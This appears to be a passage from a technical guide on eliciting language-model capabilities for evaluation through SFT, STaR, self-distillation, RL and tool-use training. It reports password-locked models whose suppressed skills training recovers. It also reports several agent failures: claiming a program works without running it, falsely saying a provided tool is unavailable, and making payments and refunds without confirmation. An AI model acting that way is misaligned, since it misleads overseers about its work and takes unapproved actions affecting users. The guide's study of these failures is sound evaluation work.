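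Extra attempts help when the model's success rate is 5% but soon become impractical at 1%. *STaR* handles tasks with such low success rates by using the known answers. The method starts with a few solved examples (ten for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge). GPT-J attempts every training question with these examples in its prompt, and the reasoning traces that reach the right answer go into the training set. For each question it got wrong, the researchers give it the correct answer as a hint, and it writes reasoning that leads to that answer. They then remove the hint from the stored prompt, so the trace looks as if the model had found the answer unaided. They fine-tune the original GPT-J on both kinds of trace, have the improved model attempt all the questions again, and repeat until the score stops rising.

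The table gives GPT-J's accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted for a direct answer | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Prompted to reason | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR, without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR, with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

Answer-only training beat prompting on both tests, as one might expect for a model that reasoned so poorly when prompted. But an evaluator who relied on answer-only training would have underestimated the score GPT-J could reach on CommonsenseQA by 12.5 points. STaR needs a model that can already solve some of the tasks, and it didn't work with GPT-2 even on arithmetic.

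The hints helped more on CommonsenseQA, where they added traces for 8.5% of the training questions, than on GSM8K, where they added only 0.5%. Knowing the answer to a word problem doesn't reveal the steps, but it is easy to write a sentence in favour of any option in a list. Such sentences are also the most likely to be invented justifications. Zelikman and colleagues found traces that consisted only of claims that the answer must have some property, that one option has it, and that this option is therefore correct, with no evidence that the option has the property.

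### How much of the solution to reveal

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) show that training a model on responses it wrote with hints can sharply lower its test scores. They trained separate copies of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on two sets of 800 correct responses that the model had written to mathematics problems. Training on responses it had written unaided changed its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems little, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on responses it had written with a complete correct solution in view lowered that score to 20.2%, and lowered its score on the easier MATH-500 problems from 92.2% to 65.5%.

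The guided responses were about 2,000 tokens long, compared with 12,000 for the unaided ones, and contained far fewer words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check". A model that has already been given the solution doesn't need to express doubt or try another approach. Training on these responses teaches it to write with the same confidence when it has no solution to follow. Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the missing expressions of uncertainty. But the guided responses were also much shorter, so this comparison can't separate the effect of removing those words from the effect of showing less working.

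What the model writes depends heavily on how much help it gets. Kim and colleagues took 100 problems that the model solved between one-eighth and one-half of the time. With the full solution, including its trace, the model got 98% right in an average of 1,873 tokens. With only the short final write-up, it got 78% right in an average of 12,036 tokens, nearly as many as the 13,054 it used unaided. An evaluator who needs hints should therefore reveal as little as possible. STaR's hint, a bare answer, reveals less than a full solution, but nobody in these studies tested whether revealing less makes the resulting traces safe to train on.

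An evaluator can test for an invented justification by cutting the trace before it states the answer and having the model finish it several times without the hint. If the steps help, the model should succeed more often than it does from the question alone. Fan and colleagues used a similar probe for another purpose, giving a non-reasoning model longer and longer openings of a reasoning model's trace. On 68–75% of the problems, a longer opening could turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the evaluator should cut the trace at several points before rejecting it.

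### Self-distillation

A dataset of expert answers without traces can still be useful if the model sees each answer in its prompt instead of copying it. Shenfeld and colleagues call their version of this self-distillation fine-tuning. It uses the model in two roles. The student sees only the question x and writes its own attempt y. The teacher is the same model with the demonstration c in its prompt, as an example of a response, and an instruction to answer in its own way and include its thinking. Training changes the student to reduce

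L = average over the student's attempts of [log p(y | x) − log p(y | x, c)]

The KL divergence between the model's teacher and student roles is zero when the demonstration no longer changes what the model would write, which means the student has learned all it can from the demonstration. The researchers compared the two roles token by token and got their best results with the reverse KL divergence. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher improves as well.

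The method should preserve the student's reasoning because the teacher is also a reasoning model. The teacher still writes a reasoning trace when its prompt contains a short answer, so the student is never trained on a target that begins with the answer.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on Olmo-3-7B-Think, using about 20,000 medical questions whose demonstrations had no reasoning traces. GPT-5-mini graded the responses to 1,000 separate questions.

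| Model | Accuracy | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 4,612 tokens |
| After ordinary SFT | 23.5% | 3,273 tokens |
| After self-distillation | 43.7% | 4,180 tokens |

Ordinary SFT left the model almost 8 points below its starting score, and an evaluator who used it would have underestimated the model by 20 points compared with self-distillation on the same data. The evaluator couldn't tell from the average length whether every trace became shorter or some disappeared, and would need the valid reasoning rate to find out. Olmo may also be unusually easy to damage, since it fared much worse than the other models in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* after SFT on a teacher's traces. Shenfeld and colleagues ran the experiment without traces only on this model and in one subject.

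Self-distillation takes about four times as long as SFT and 2.5 times the computation. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while the 7-billion and 14-billion versions did 4 and 7 points better. The student sometimes copies phrases such as "Based on the text" although it has no text to refer to. The researchers prevented this by excluding the first few tokens from the loss. In a variant that needs less computation, the model writes responses with the demonstration in its prompt and then trains on them by SFT. This variant beat ordinary SFT but not the full method.

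Kim and colleagues found that a closely related form of self-distillation can fail in mathematics, although it had worked well in chemistry. When the teacher's prompt included the full solution, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's performance on AIME 2024 dropped by about 40%. Removing the reasoning trace from that solution made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it. The medical demonstrations had no reasoning traces, which may be one reason they did not cause a similar drop.

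### Which correct traces to keep

Two correct traces for the same problem can differ greatly in how useful they are for training. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B for the same 500,000 mathematics problems, kept only the correct ones, and trained four smaller models on each set. All four did better on average when trained on the GPT-OSS traces, by about 5 points for three models and 21 for Llama-3.1-8B. Yet training loss was far lower on the DeepSeek traces, at 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6, because many of their tokens were routine and easy to predict. Training loss is therefore a poor way for an evaluator to choose between sets of traces.

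Li and colleagues attribute the difference to branching. About 33% of the steps in DeepSeek's traces proposed a new approach, compared with 23% in GPT-OSS's, and the trained models learned to jump between ideas without following them through. Removing the half of DeepSeek's traces with the most branching words, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 57.4% to 59.6%, while removing the other half lowered it to 56.2%.

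A moderate amount of hesitation may be best, which could explain why this result seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who count some of the same words as signs of useful doubt. Li and colleagues removed the traces with the most branching and kept many that still hesitated, while the guided traces in the other study had lost nearly all their hesitation. Similarly, in one study that Yu and colleagues describe, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length, which was greater for harder tasks and smaller for more capable models. But filtering by length alone is risky. When Li and colleagues removed the longest fifth of the traces, Qwen3-8B's average fell by almost 3 points.

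### Mixing in other examples

An evaluator may have traces for only some of the demonstrations and be tempted to train on all of them. Suppose a share m of the demonstrations has traces, and nothing in the prompts distinguishes these from the rest. If the model starts with a trace with probability q, that choice adds an average of

−m log q − (1 − m) log(1 − q)

to the loss. This is lowest when q = m, so a model trained long enough will skip its working about as often as the data does. Take the invented model from earlier, which after training gets 90% right with reasoning and 35% without. If half its demonstrations have traces, it ends up near 62%. It needs traces in about 95% of them to match its prompted score of 87%.

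The way the training software averages the loss can push the model further toward answering without reasoning. If the software first averages the loss within each example, the first token of a three-token answer counts 1,000 times as much as the first token of a 3,000-token reasoning trace. With equal numbers of these answers and traces, the loss would then be lowest when the model reasons only about 0.1% of the time.

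Reasoning examples from other subjects don't solve this, because the model can learn to reason on those subjects and still answer immediately on the tested kind of task. They are more useful for protecting its other skills. In a related repair, Shenfeld and colleagues took a model after SFT and trained it on general prompts to match its original behaviour. This recovered some, but not all, of its lost general abilities.

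Leaving some of the reasoning out of the training examples can be harmless if the amount left out depends on the task. In the *Hint Tuning* data, 36% of the examples had almost no trace, and a non-reasoning model had been able to solve these without help. Another 26% had the opening part of a trace, and 38% had a complete one. After training on this mixture, the three R1-Distill models scored within a point of their original averages, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost about 3 points. These results don't support removing traces at random, and none of the studies establishes a ratio that works in general. The safest approach is to include a trace in every demonstration of the tested task and to choose any proportion of general examples by trying a few proportions on the development tasks.

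### How many demonstrations are enough

The number of examples needed depends on whether the model already has the skill. A handful of written solutions unlocked the password-locked models, and Yu and colleagues report that fewer than 1,000 carefully chosen examples are often enough to bring out reasoning. Teaching a new procedure can take far more examples, and in some cases adding data made models worse.

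Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, derive the required amount for a toy problem. Their model learns to estimate D unknown numbers from L noisy observations by imitating a standard step-by-step method. It sees M training tasks with K worked steps each. When D is large, it learns the method exactly if

M(K − 1) / D > max(1, D / L)

With 100 unknowns and 200 observations, the model needs more than 100 tasks if each includes two worked steps, but only a little over 25 if each includes five. Longer demonstrations can make up for fewer of them. When there are fewer observations than unknowns, adding worked steps can at first make long reasoning worse, because a partly learned procedure amplifies its errors. Language models are far more complicated, but this result is a reason not to abandon worked demonstrations after one disappointing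 run with a small set.

To look for the right number of demonstrations, an evaluator can train on, say, 50, 200 and 800 and compare the development scores. Each run should have enough training steps for a fair comparison, although many passes over a small set can also harm performance. If the score is still rising at 800, the model could probably do better with more data.

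## Using answers to score the model's attempts instead of as text to imitate

An evaluator with an answer-only dataset can use reinforcement learning (RL) to train a model without teaching it to skip its reasoning. The model reasons however it likes before answering, and the evaluator uses the known answer only to score the result, not as training text. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely, including the reasoning that led to them.

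### The objective and its gradient

Suppose the model writes a trace r and then an answer a. The reward R(a) is 1 if a matches the known answer k, and 0 otherwise. Training tries to raise the expected reward:

J = average of R(a) over the model's own traces and answers

Each update moves the weights in the direction

average of R(a) × [∇ log p(r | x) + ∇ log p(a | x, r)]

where ∇ (the gradient) is the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. SFT on the bare answer moves the weights in the direction

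∇ log p(k | x)

SFT on final answers always raises the probability that the model writes the known answer straight after the question. RL does this only when one of the model's own attempts gave the answer immediately and was correct.

The invented model from earlier reasons on a share q of tasks and gets 90% of those right, compared with 30% of the tasks it answers immediately. Its expected reward is 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q), which increases with q. RL therefore pushes this model to reason more often, the opposite of the effect of SFT on the same dataset.

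### One update

Take the earlier question about how many moles of carbon dioxide form when two moles of propane burn completely. The known answer is 6, and the model makes four attempts.

| Attempt | What the model writes first | Answer | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Balances the equation, finds three moles per mole of propane, and doubles it | 6 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Balances the equation but forgets to double | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
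| 3 | Nothing | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Counts the carbon atoms in two molecules of propane | 6 | 1 | +0.5 |

Subtracting the average compares each attempt with the others on the same question, which makes the updates less noisy. The number in the last column multiplies the gradient for the whole attempt, so every token of attempts 1 and 4 becomes more likely and every token of attempts 2 and 3 less likely. The two successful attempts used different methods, and neither had to match anyone else's text.

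Sometimes an immediate answer will be right, and the update will make such answers more likely. Over many questions, though, the invented model's average reward is 0.87 when it reasons on 95% of tasks. Attempts with reasoning average 0.03 above that, and immediate answers average 0.57 below it.

### When success is rare

If all the attempts at a question fail, the last column contains only zeros and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 6% chance of at least one success in 64. If an evaluator sampled 64 attempts at each of 1,000 such tasks, the model would generate 64,000 responses and succeed at least once on about 62 of the tasks. For a 95% chance of at least one success on a given task, it would need about 3,000 attempts.

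OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, states that RL cannot improve a model with a 0% success rate. The password-locked models had this problem in mathematics. A low score after RL on very hard tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the skill. Tasks that the model always solves don't improve it either, because all the attempts get the same reward.

A model's success rate may also be zero because of the format of its responses. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tried RL on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that followed instructions poorly. Its responses were long and rambling, so the grader could not find answers to reward, and every run failed. The researchers point out that DeepSeek had succeeded with RL alone on a different model.

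RL may not repair a model that SFT has damaged. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to a model overtrained with SFT, the model did not recover its ability to handle changed rules. Answer-only training could cause a similar problem. If it leaves a model reasoning on only 2% of attempts, a set of eight attempts has a 15% chance of including any reasoning to reinforce. Starting RL from the original model is safer.

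### Lucky guesses and shorter reasoning

Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions also earn the reward, just as they pass when an evaluator filters attempts by their final answer. Their effect tends to average out if some kinds of reasoning do better than guessing. If none do, reasoning earns no more than an immediate guess, so the reward doesn't preserve it. OpenAI recommends making guessing harder by asking for open-ended answers or splitting broad categories into narrower ones.

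Penalising length can also remove useful reasoning. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and the reward falls by a fixed amount for each token. If 2,000 tokens of working raise the success rate by 60 percentage points, the working increases the expected reward as long as the penalty is below 0.0003 per token. If they raise it by only 2 points, any penalty above 0.00001 per token makes immediate answers more rewarding. A low token limit during training has a similar effect, because an attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer receives no reward.

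Reasoning can become shorter even without a penalty for length. According to the OpenAI guide, the average number of reasoning tokens often changes drastically during training, as the model learns to get the same reward with fewer tokens or a higher reward with more. An evaluator should track this number alongside the score on development tasks. If both fall, training may have removed reasoning the model needed.

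### Starting with a few demonstrations

A short round of SFT on worked demonstrations can make success common enough for RL to begin. If it raises the success rate from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 6% to 96%. SFT can also teach the model to put its answer where the grader reads it. Chu and colleagues used SFT this way before all their successful RL runs.

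This first round can do the same harm as any other SFT on someone else's reasoning, so it should stop once the model succeeds regularly. Yu and colleagues warn that imitating demonstrations too closely can also make a model's attempts too similar, which leaves RL few alternatives to compare.

The evaluator doesn't need a worked solution for every task. Some methods that Yu and colleagues describe use SFT only for tasks the model fails on every attempt, and RL for tasks it sometimes solves. Another, TRAPO, uses SFT on the opening of an expert's solution and RL on the model's own continuation.

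### Answers that a program cannot check

A program can compare two numbers, but it may not detect that two descriptions of a chemical process mean the same thing. Usually, another language model, the grader, compares the answers instead. The grader uses memory and computing time, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, avoid the checker with a method they call VeriFree. The model writes a trace, and the software then inserts the reference answer k after it and calculates how likely the model was to write that answer. This probability is the reward:

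J = average of p(k | x, r) over the model's own traces

If only one exact answer counts as correct, this objective equals the ordinary one, because p(k | x, r) is the chance that the model would go on to earn a reward of 1. It also makes the updates less noisy, since they no longer depend on which answer the model happens to pick after the trace. The update direction is

average of p(k | x, r) × [∇ log p(r | x) + ∇ log p(k | x, r)]

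The last term is SFT on the reference answer, but the answer follows a reasoning trace, and the term gets more weight when the trace is good. Suppose a trace ends with seven apples left when the correct answer is six. The model is then unlikely to write "6", so the example has little effect. Two related methods, JLB and LaTRO, give the answer term full weight after every trace, so they would train the model to write "6" even after a trace that ends in seven. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this could encourage poor reasoning, and they cite an earlier finding that such methods did worse than RL with a checker.

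They trained three Qwen3 base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The thinking-mode scores come from Alibaba's finished versions of the same models.

| Model size | Base model | RL with a model as checker | VeriFree | Alibaba's version, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 52.0 |
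| 4 billion | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 62.7 |
| 8 billion | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 | 66.9 |

VeriFree did about as well as RL with a checker, and reasoning did not disappear. The 4-billion-parameter model's average response grew from 825 to 1,241 tokens. In another run, a model trained on data with all the mathematics removed still improved at mathematics.

The comparison with thinking mode is less certain. Thinking lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's engineering score from 46.2% to 38.7%, but responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, and some may have reached that limit before finishing. The experiment also started from base models, so it doesn't test whether VeriFree preserves the traces of a finished reasoning model.

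Zhou and colleagues kept only training questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. Longer answers would be difficult because the reward is the product of their tokens' probabilities. If every token of a 100-token answer had a probability of 90%, the reward would be about 0.00003. A correct answer written differently from the reference also gets no credit, so a model that would write "1.6" may score poorly against a reference of "8/5". When they added equivalent answers to a mathematics dataset, results improved slightly.

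### What SFT and RL preserve

Chu and colleagues compared SFT and RL by changing the rules after training. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model learned to navigate a city with compass directions and then had to use directions such as "left" and "right". Each task had a text version and an image version. SFT and RL started from the same model and used the same amount of compute. The table gives success rates for the card game and accuracy per step for navigation, in per cent, under the changed rules.

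| Task | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The prompt stated the new rules, so the model could have adapted by following them. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably means the model kept using compass directions, much as a model trained on bare answers keeps giving them when prompted to reason.

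Part of RL's advantage may come from the feedback the model received between attempts. In the text card game, RL added 6 percentage points under the changed rules when the model could check and revise its answer up to ten times, but only half a point when it had one check.

Before the work on self-distillation, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured in *RL's Razor* how training on a new task affects unrelated skills. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, with dozens of settings, and tested it on six benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with RL kept nearly all their earlier performance, while those trained with SFT lost much of it. The loss was greatest when the new task was mathematics.

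The mathematics dataset contained only final answers, so the researchers faced the same choice as an evaluator with answer-only data. For RL, they used the answers to score the model's attempts. For SFT, they had DeepSeek-R1 write solutions and kept one correct solution per problem. SFT did more damage than RL even though its examples included reasoning.

The model tended to forget more the further its behaviour on the new task moved from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. In a small experiment with images of digits, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models, it explained 71%.

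A calculation with the invented model shows why RL can stay closer. Let S be the set of correct responses and p(S) the chance that the original model gives one. Among all models that always succeed, the closest one keeps the correct responses in their original proportions, and its KL divergence from the original is

−log p(S) = −log 0.87 = 0.14 nats

A model that always writes the bare correct answer is much further away:

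−log(0.05 × 0.30) = 4.2 nats

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL reaches the successful model closest to the original, but only under idealised conditions that real networks don't fully meet. Their proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, although both directions predicted it well in the digit experiment.

RL has this advantage mainly because it trains on the model's own text. Lai and colleagues had suggested that RL forgets less because it also learns from wrong attempts. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues removed the wrong attempts and trained only on fresh correct ones. The model kept its old skills about as well as with full RL. Training on another model's right and wrong responses caused about as much forgetting as ordinary SFT.

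SFT can match RL when its examples are close enough to what the model would write. In the digit experiment, the model forgot less after SFT on examples chosen to change it as little as possible than it did after RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model did as well as RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that take images as input, also treats the gap as a problem with the data and proposes filtering the SFT examples. It cites evidence that, for relatively small models, SFT on a stronger model's responses can improve reasoning more than RL does.

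These comparisons favour RL for preserving existing skills, but the card, navigation and mathematics tests all used fairly small models, and none compared RL with SFT on bare answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found much the same trade-off when they repeated SFT on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, whereas Lobo and colleagues had found smaller losses in larger models. It is still unclear how large the difference is in the most capable models.

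### Closed models with hidden traces

An outside evaluator usually can't put reasoning into the training examples for a closed reasoning model. According to a reply in the OpenAI user forum thread *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini*, customers cannot train the company's reasoning models on reasoning they wrote themselves. RL avoids this restriction because the customer supplies only questions and a grader, and the developer's software generates the hidden reasoning traces and reinforces the successful ones.

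OpenAI has offered this service but is ending access to it. Its guide lists only one model, o4-mini, released in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. OpenAI plans to shut down o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions on October 23, 2026, and to stop all new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform on January 6, 2027. Microsoft (2026) was still expanding its own service for o4-mini in April, with training in more than 13 Azure regions. Evaluators who use Azure should check whether Microsoft's service will close too. Google Cloud's tuning guide for Gemini 2.5, discussed earlier, describes training on example responses instead.

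An evaluator who still has access can monitor the hidden reasoning indirectly, because OpenAI reports the average number of reasoning tokens at each training step. If the count falls towards zero, the model is probably skipping its reasoning, but a high count doesn't show that the reasoning is good. OpenAI also keeps the three saved versions of the model that score highest on the validation questions.

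Safety checks may prevent tests of dangerous skills. OpenAI screens the training data automatically, then tests the finished model in 13 categories, including advice on illegal acts, and blocks it if it fails too often. A dataset about hacking or weapons might not pass these checks.

An evaluator who can't run this training can ask the developer to run it and return the scores and token counts. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can still use the known answers to choose a prompt on the development tasks, with the thinking budget at its highest setting. Prompting can't teach the model to skip its reasoning, but it may miss skills that only training would reveal.

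### What it costs

RL takes far more compute than SFT on bare answers because the model has to write out many attempts. Zhou and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model for about 3,000 steps, each with eight attempts at 16 questions. That makes 384,000 responses, or roughly 240 to 300 million tokens if they were about as long as the model's test responses. The answers to the same 48,000 questions would contain fewer than 300,000 tokens. SFT would also have to process the questions, but it wouldn't have to generate any text. The RL run needed eight H100 data-centre graphics processors.

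A run can also be much smaller. OpenAI reports that in one step of a real 20-step job, the model made about 500 attempts and wrote 1.7 million reasoning tokens. The step took 12 minutes, including about four for generating the attempts and seven for updating the weights. If the other steps were similar, the whole job took about four hours.

Collecting the model's correct attempts once and training on them with SFT costs less than RL, which needs new attempts as the model changes. OpenAI suggests trying RL on several dozen to a few hundred examples before paying for a large run. The evaluator can choose these examples from tasks that the prompted model solved on only some attempts in the baseline measurements.

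## Training examples for tools and multi-step procedures

Many capability tests let a model use tools, such as a calculator, a search engine or a command-line terminal. The model writes a call, outside software runs it, and the result is added to the model's input. A model that works through a task in a series of these calls is called an agent. Training data with only final answers leaves out the calls as well as the reasoning, so training on it can teach an agent to answer without using its tools.

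The failure looks different with each tool:

- With a calculator, the model writes a number of about the right size with some wrong digits.
- With a search engine, it answers from memory, and the answer may be out of date.
- With a terminal, it reports that a program works without having run it.
- With a fixed procedure, such as a ten-step check of a dataset, it gives its verdict after the first few steps, or before any of them.

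An evaluator who looks only at the score can't tell any of these from a lack of skill.

### One question in two formats

Suppose a bike-hire company keeps its trips in a database, and the question is by what percentage the average trip got longer between May and June. An answer-only demonstration contains just the question and "20.9%". The table shows the same demonstration as a full record, with the tool calls written in plain words.

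| Step | Reasoning | Call or answer | Returned text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer needs the average trip length in each month, so start with May. | Average of "minutes" where "month" is May | Error: no column "month". Columns: "date", "minutes" |
| 2 | The table stores dates, so select May by date. | Average of "minutes" from 1 to 31 May | 14.8 |
| 3 | June needs the same query. | Average of "minutes" from 1 to 30 June | 17.9 |
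| 4 | The rise is the difference divided by the May average. | (17.9 − 14.8) / 14.8 × 100 | 20.9459 |
| 5 | Both averages cover a whole month and the calculation ran, so nothing is left to do. | 20.9% | None |

A bare answer is an even worse training target here than in mathematics. A mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so a model can sometimes learn to do the steps internally. Here the two averages are in the database, so a model can't work them out from the question, however many layers it has. If the answer could be any of 200 equally likely values, the average loss on databases the model hasn't seen cannot fall below ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats. Training loss can fall below that only if the model memorises the answers to the training questions, which doesn't help with a new database, although the habit of answering immediately does carry over.

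Not every question needs a tool. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning on tool-use examples alone made a model call tools far more often but lowered its accuracy on GSM8K and two sets of factual questions. Accuracy rose on a set of questions about obscure facts, which the model was less likely to know. Training on a mixture of examples with and without tools gave higher accuracy on every set than training on tool use alone.

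### What a full record should contain

Let rₜ be the reasoning in turn t, aₜ the call, and hₜ everything that came before, including the text returned by earlier calls. The last turn, k, contains reasoning and a final answer y. In this notation, the standard loss that *ACC* (2026) gives for training agents is

L = −[log p(r₁, a₁ | h₁) + … + log p(rₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁ | hₖ₋₁)] − log p(rₖ, y | hₖ)

The returned text stays in the model's context, but the loss excludes it. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) and *TriPhysBench* (2026) describe the same loss mask. Without this mask, training would reward the model for inventing results, such as writing "14.8" itself after the query. *ACC* criticises the standard loss for mostly teaching the model to choose the next call and only weakly training it to use details from text returned many turns earlier.

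The reasoning before each call also affects how well the model uses its tools. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images, on demonstrations with two tools, one that enlarges part of an image and one that runs Python code. They then trained it with RL and tested it on 6,431 questions about images, charts and mathematics. Removing about half the reasoning before each call in the demonstrations, while keeping the calls and answers, lowered the final accuracy from 67.9% to 65.9%. They deleted sentences from the middle of each passage, where the reason for the call can appear. To keep the amount of reasoning seen in training equal, they gave the model four passes through the shortened demonstrations instead of two. It therefore saw each call twice as often, which may have contributed to the drop.

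Total reasoning is a poor guide to which records to keep. Hu and colleagues started from records with many calls and reached 69.8% accuracy by keeping those with the most reasoning per call. Keeping those with the most reasoning in total gave only 65.2%, because that rule tends to select records with many barely explained calls. Training on the whole set gave 66.2%, and a random selection with about the same mix of tools, sources and lengths as the best subset gave 68.4%. The mix therefore explains more than half of the best subset's gain over the whole set.

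Each tool call has to be in the exact format that the test software reads. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, tested Microsoft's Phi-4-mini on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. The official software found no calls in any of the model's responses, so the model scored zero on one main group of tests. It had often written the call as ordinary Python code. It scored 24.7% with more lenient software, and 74.5% with the official software after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About a third of the apparent gain therefore came from the format. Evaluators should correct such mismatches in the prompted baseline before training.

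Records of flawless runs give the model nothing to imitate when a call fails. The bike-hire record is useful because step 1 shows an error message and step 2 shows a recovery. The evaluator can exclude the faulty call from the loss, so that the model learns to recover without learning to make the mistake. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a new language model, describes a way to collect such examples. The developers use a preliminary model to find the decisions where unsuccessful attempts tended to go wrong, add examples with a corrected action at similar points, and mix these with complete records.

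A training example also has to show when to stop. If an agent has a 2% chance of stopping too early at each step, it reaches the end of a 30-step task about 55% of the time. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) uses a format in which every turn contains reasoning followed by either one command or an action that ends the task. Each demonstration therefore includes many decisions to continue and one to stop.

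Training on stopping decisions can still make an agent stop too soon. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) reports fine-tuning a coding agent to stop once its own tests had passed. On 78 new tasks with two runs each, the cost fell by 56.9%, but the agent solved 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks. That is about five runs out of 156, so chance could explain it, but training on two other stopping rules also reduced the success rate, by 2.6 and 4.5 points. The 2.6-point drop came from training on a rule to stop after the tests had passed four times, and the agent stopped earlier than the rule specified.

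### Matching the tools and limits of the test

The demonstrations should use the same tools as the test, with the same names and the same limits on calls, response length and running time. Hu and colleagues, for example, allowed eight tool calls and 8,192 tokens in both RL and testing. If the demonstrations come from a system that lets a command run for ten minutes and the test stops it after one, the model may learn to start commands that cannot finish. It may also learn to give up too soon if the demonstrations had tighter limits than the test.

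Training software also limits the length of each record. The terminal-agent study set this limit at 16,384 tokens. Some software cuts off the end of a longer record, which contains the stopping decision and the answer, while other software drops the whole record from the training set. Both affect the longest tasks most, so the evaluator should count how many records exceed the limit.

A model trained only with tools may do badly without them. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that SFT on records of tool use lowered a reasoning model's accuracy without tools from 54.3% to 34.1% on BeyondAIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The model wrote programs it could not run, made up their output and kept revising them, so 44% of its responses reached the token limit. Adding text-only records to the training data raised accuracy to 49.0%, though 19% of responses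 still reached the limit. An evaluator who plans to test a model both with and without tools therefore needs demonstrations of both kinds.

### Tool use before and after narrow fine-tuning

There is little direct evidence on how answer-only data affects agents, and none of the studies in this section trained an agent only on final answers and compared its score with that of the same model when only prompted. Two of them show that narrow fine-tuning can almost stop a model from calling tools. The table gives their BFCL results in per cent. The last column covers prompts where no tool fits the request and the model should decline to call one.

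| Model | Training | Correct calls | Correctly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| | Tool-use data that included refusals | 31.4 | 95.8 |
| | The same kind of data with refusals filtered out | 84.8 | 75.0 |
| | Filtered data plus requests that no offered tool fits | 86.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 89.4 | 80.0 |
| | 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics | 4.6 | 95.8 |
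| | Then 100 records of tool use | 83.8 | 21.7 |

Kovalenko and Redchych trained the smaller model on simulated office tasks and public tool-use data. With the unfiltered data, its success rate on the office tasks rose from 53% to 99%. On BFCL, however, it made no tool call on 374 of 400 simple prompts, while the original model had made one on every prompt. In 255 of those cases, the response stated that the model lacked a tool the prompt had provided. Most of the other responses worked out the answer in prose, which is close to the failure expected from answer-only data.

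The public data included about 780 examples with refusal phrases such as "I don't have access to tools", and the office data included an arithmetic question answered in prose. About 16% of all the examples began without a tool call. The model apparently learned to answer any request for a calculation without calling a tool. The office tasks did not reveal the problem because each one either clearly needed a tool or was clearly off topic. After filtering, the model again made a call on all 400 prompts. These results come from a small model trained once on each dataset.

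Filtering also removed examples of declining for good reasons, so the model called tools more often when none of them fitted. Adding requests that were similar to a tool's purpose but outside it corrected this. However, on an unseen set of shopping tasks, it also increased the number of payments, cancellations and refunds that the model made without confirmation, from 24 to 64. Both fixes changed decisions that the other tests did not measure.

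The larger model is Goedel-Prover-V2, which writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, found that it had almost completely stopped calling tools, even when the prompt told it to. They then trained it on 100 records of searches in a theorem library. Its BFCL score mostly recovered, although BFCL uses unrelated tools and a different call format. As with the password-locked models, such a fast recovery suggests that the earlier training had suppressed the skill without erasing it.

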